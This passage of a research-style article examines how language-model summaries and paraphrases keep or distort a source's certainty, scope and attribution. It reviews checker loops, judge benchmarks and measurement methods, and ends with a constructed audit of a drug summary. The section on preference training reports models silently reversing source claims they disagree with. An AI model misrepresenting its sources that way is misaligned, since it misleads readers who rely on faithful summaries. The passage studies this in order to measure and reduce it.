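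The instructions in *TriQua* (2026), a fact-checking method, handle attribution well by treating it as the main fact. They turn "the researchers estimate that drug D prevents 100 falls a year" into a fact about what the researchers estimate, so a later step can't drop the researchers without losing the whole fact.

Certainty is harder to record. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 500 clinical expressions into five levels of certainty, it chose the right level for 78.4%. It did worst on the levels "possible" and "probable", which roughly correspond to "may" and "probably". A record should therefore store the source's own word instead of a level chosen by the model.

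Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, give another reason to keep the source's own hedges. They studied the hedges that 13 models used in their own answers and estimated how confident each model was when it used a given hedge. That confidence varied from task to task. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but largely because unhedged answers stood apart. Without those answers, the rank correlation between tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A model's own use of "likely" is therefore a poor guide to the confidence a source expresses with that word.

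### A second model as checker

A second model can compare each draft with the source and send back any that change its meaning. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses this loop in mathematics. One model rewrites a paper as a structured set of theorems and proofs, and a checker looks for strengthened or weakened claims and added or dropped assumptions. Any part that fails goes back for rewriting. For preserving certainty in ordinary prose, Belem and colleagues only propose such a loop.

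The loop can correct only the errors its checker catches. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "some streams" to "all streams" or "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". One version of each passage contained only that change. In another, a model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence. Four models judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the source. They judged the reworded versions a second time with a short checklist covering qualifications, possibility, frequency, scope and causal claims. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved an altered passage.

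| Judge | Planted change only | Reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

A paraphrase rewords nearly everything, so a judge with only a general instruction about meaning would probably miss many changes. Sometimes the judge noticed a change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek approved one edit as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", then rejected the same text when it had the checklist. The checklist seems to help partly by specifying which differences count.

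The checklist might also make a judge reject good paraphrases. The only acceptable texts in the experiment were passages with nothing changed but the heading, and GLM rejected about 10% of those when it had the checklist. Kaliutau did not test faithful paraphrases of whole passages. A review of 24 reworded passages also found that 20 had possible changes besides the planted one, so the judges may have rejected some passages because of those changes. Still, every judge did better when the altered sentence was in an otherwise unchanged passage. A developer could try to recreate that advantage by showing the checker one sentence at a time beside its source.

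### Training on faithful rewrites

Developers could also train models to preserve a source's level of certainty, either by showing them many rewrites that match their sources or by letting them produce several rewrites and rewarding the most faithful. Belem and colleagues and Du and colleagues both suggest this, but neither group has tried it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports related training that teaches models to hedge according to their confidence in their own answers. That could be counterproductive in a paraphrase, because a model that was sure about drug D might replace the researchers' "may" with "almost certainly".

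Preference training for goals other than faithfulness can make models less faithful to their sources. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models believe, and asked models to summarise them. Before preference training, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, had a share of faithful summaries 4 percentage points lower for claims that contradicted those beliefs than for claims that agreed with them. After training, the gap was 31 points. On safety-related topics, the share of its summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6% to 47%. Instructing models to be faithful did not solve the problem.

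That training rewarded helpful and harmless answers, so the result does not show that rewarding fidelity would fail. It suggests that training examples should include sources the model disagrees with. Zahraei and colleagues counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged and added a separate disclaimer, so a model trained to their standard could still warn readers about dangerous advice.

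### Measuring how much uncertainty survives

In the workshop paper *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) made an early attempt to measure how uncertainty transfers from articles to their summaries. They collected 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog and had GPT-4 summarise them. GPT-4 also tagged the expressions of uncertainty in the articles and summaries by type, such as "epistemic" for "it may be raining" and "condition" for "if it rains". Two linguists corrected the tags in 15 articles, and GPT-4 used their corrections to revise the rest. Its accuracy was 58.8% before the corrections and 80.4% on two further articles that the linguists checked afterwards.

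A program then matched each tagged part of a summary with the most similar passage in the article. For 67% of the tags in the summaries, the passage had a tag of the same type. The number of matched tags was 49% of all the tags in those passages.

Neither percentage is a good measure of fidelity. A summary that changed "may" to "probably" still counted as a match, because both words are epistemic. The program also checked only the parts of the summary that contained a tag, so it skipped any sentence that had lost its only hedge.

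Du and colleagues avoid this gap by starting from the source. Their program finds 9,184 pairs of a hedge and a condition, such as "possible" and "pneumonia", in the clinical documents and looks for each condition in the rewrite. It then records whether the rewrite kept, raised or lowered the level of certainty, or removed the hedge. Without the instruction to preserve uncertainty, models turned 38% to 45% of the conditions they mentioned into definite statements and over-hedged only 1% to 2%.

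These rates are approximate. Reviewers found 82% of the sampled pairs correct, and between 7% and 16% of the conditions that models mentioned fit none of the published categories. A plain-language rewrite that replaces "pneumonia" with "lung infection" may also be counted as omitting the condition. Belem and colleagues compare two texts directly, which avoids word lists but relies on a model's judgment.

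### Why measures of support miss the change

Standard quality scores can stay high when a summary gets certainty wrong. Du and colleagues computed BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The score was around 82% for every combination of task and instruction, although the share of conditions with the right certainty ranged from 34% to 63%.

Citation accuracy can mislead in the same way. Under the usual definition, a citation is accurate if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. Suppose a summary reads "Drug D, which researchers tested in two small trials, prevents falls" and cites the trial report. The report supports the part about the trials, so the citation passes even if the trials didn't establish that the drug prevents falls. A stricter measure, citation coverage, requires support for every claim in the sentence, so a careful rater should reject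 the sentence in that case.

But even a strict test of support misses deflation. A source establishing that smoking causes lung cancer also supports the sentence "Smoking may cause lung cancer." Worledge and colleagues define one of their forms of rewriting as conveying no more information than its source, so a summary that added "may" to every sentence would meet that definition.

Some checks are designed to ignore changes in certainty. The guidelines for human raters in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same factual claim. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits sentences into separate claims and checks that each contains one assertion, that no names, dates or numbers are missing, and that no claim repeats another, so a claim can lose the word "may" and still pass.

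A low score does not reliably indicate a fault either. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that scores from six automated measures of factual consistency changed even when a rewrite preserved the meaning.

### A worked audit

An auditor can avoid these problems by listing the source's claims and judging each part of a claim's epistemic status separately. The constructed example below compares ten claims from an expert panel's report with a summary that begins "According to the panel". In the table, ↑ means stronger, ↓ weaker, = unchanged and – missing. A broader scope, a basis that sounds more substantial and an attribution to someone with more authority all count as stronger.

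| | Panel's report | Summary | Certainty | Basis | Scope | Force | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In adults over 65, drug D may reduce falls, according to two small trials. | In adults over 65, drug D reduces falls, according to clinical research. | ↑ | ↑ | = | = | = |
| 2 | We suggest drug D for adults over 65 who fell in the past year. | The panel recommends drug D for adults over 65. | = | = | ↑ | ↑ | = |
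| 3 | Drug D makes one patient in ten dizzy (data on 400 patients). | Drug D may make one patient in ten dizzy. | ↓ | – | = | = | = |
| 4 | Patients with kidney disease must not take drug D. | Patients with kidney disease should be careful with drug D. | = | = | = | ↓ | = |
| 5 | Exercise classes reduce falls, according to a review of 60 trials. | Exercise classes probably reduce falls, according to some studies. | ↓ | ↓ | = | = | = |
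| 6 | The manufacturer says the tablets may work within a week. | The tablets work within a week. | ↑ | = | = | = | ↑ |
| 7 | Vitamin D probably does not prevent falls in people living at home. | Vitamin D does not prevent falls. | ↑ | = | ↑ | = | = |
| 8 | Drug D costs £4 a month. | Drug D costs £4 a month. | = | = | = | = | = |
| 9 | No trial of drug D lasted longer than six months. | *(omitted)* | – | – | – | – | – |
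| 10 | Poor eyesight increases the risk of falls at every age. | Poor eyesight may increase the risk of falls in old age. | ↓ | = | ↓ | = | = |

The summary keeps nine of the ten claims. These are the rates for those nine:

| Part | Stronger | Weaker | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Basis | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Scope | 22% | 11% | 0% |
| Force | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Attribution | 11% | 0% | 0% |

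Suppose the auditor reports only the average change in certainty, measured in GRADE levels. Deleting "may" raises a claim two levels and deleting "probably" raises it one, while adding these words lowers it by the same amounts. The increases are 2, 2 and 1, and the decreases are 2, 1 and 2, so the average is zero, the same as for a perfect summary, although six of the nine claims have the wrong certainty. Eight of the nine have changed in at least one of their five parts.

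The changes also don't cancel out for the reader. The summary overstates the benefit of drug D, understates its side effect, softens the warning about kidney disease and casts doubt on exercise, the best-supported alternative, all of which make drug D look more attractive. An auditor should therefore report the rates and also list the changes that could affect a decision, since the rates give the kidney warning no more weight than the remark about eyesight.

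Readers often disagree about how certain a claim is, so at least two people should mark the claims independently. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains six questions about certainty that could guide them, such as whether the summary presents a hypothesis as an established fact. Four of the six cover only overstatement, so an auditor would need to add questions about unnecessary hedges. The auditor should also check the summary for claims that are not in the source, because a list of the source's claims would not include them.

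### What each kind of rendering could require

The scheme below is a proposal, not an existing standard. It requires more where readers expect the rendering to stay closer to the source.

| Rendering | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The exact words, with any hedge or limit that applies to them | The panel wrote that drug D "may reduce falls" in adults over 65, citing two small trials. |
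| Translation or paraphrase | All five parts of the claim's status | Two small trials suggest that drug D reduces falls in adults over 65. |
| Summary | The status of every claim it keeps, and notice of omitted conditions that would change a decision | Drug D may reduce falls in adults over 65. People with kidney disease must not take it. |
| Synthesis of several sources | Its own level of certainty, with a statement of who made the judgment and from what | Taking the panel's report and a later trial together, I think a small benefit is likely. |

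The summary in the third row can leave out the two trials because "may" already conveys the weakness of the evidence. It must include the kidney warning, because a patient with kidney disease who didn't see it might take the drug. A summary for patients should probably also include the six-month limit on the trials, which matters to someone who expects to take the tablets for years.

These requirements make answers longer. "Drug D reduces falls" has four words, while the version with its certainty, scope and basis has 14, so ten such claims would add 100 words. A writer can save some of those words by stating a shared limit once, as in "All these results come from small trials in adults over 65." This also makes the answer easier to read, because people tire of the same qualification in every sentence.

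Checking makes the system slower. Suppose 40% of its drafts change the certainty of a sentence and a perfect checker rejects them all. If every new draft has the same chance of failing, the system needs 1/0.6, or about 1.7, drafts per sentence. Belem and colleagues' comparison uses two model calls, one for each order of the texts, so each draft takes three calls to write and check, and the system would make about five calls for every one it makes now. It could save time by checking many sentences at once, and it could quote the source for any sentence that fails repeatedly. A company could also display the answer immediately and check it afterwards, but it would have to show the reader any correction, as an interpreter corrects the record in court.
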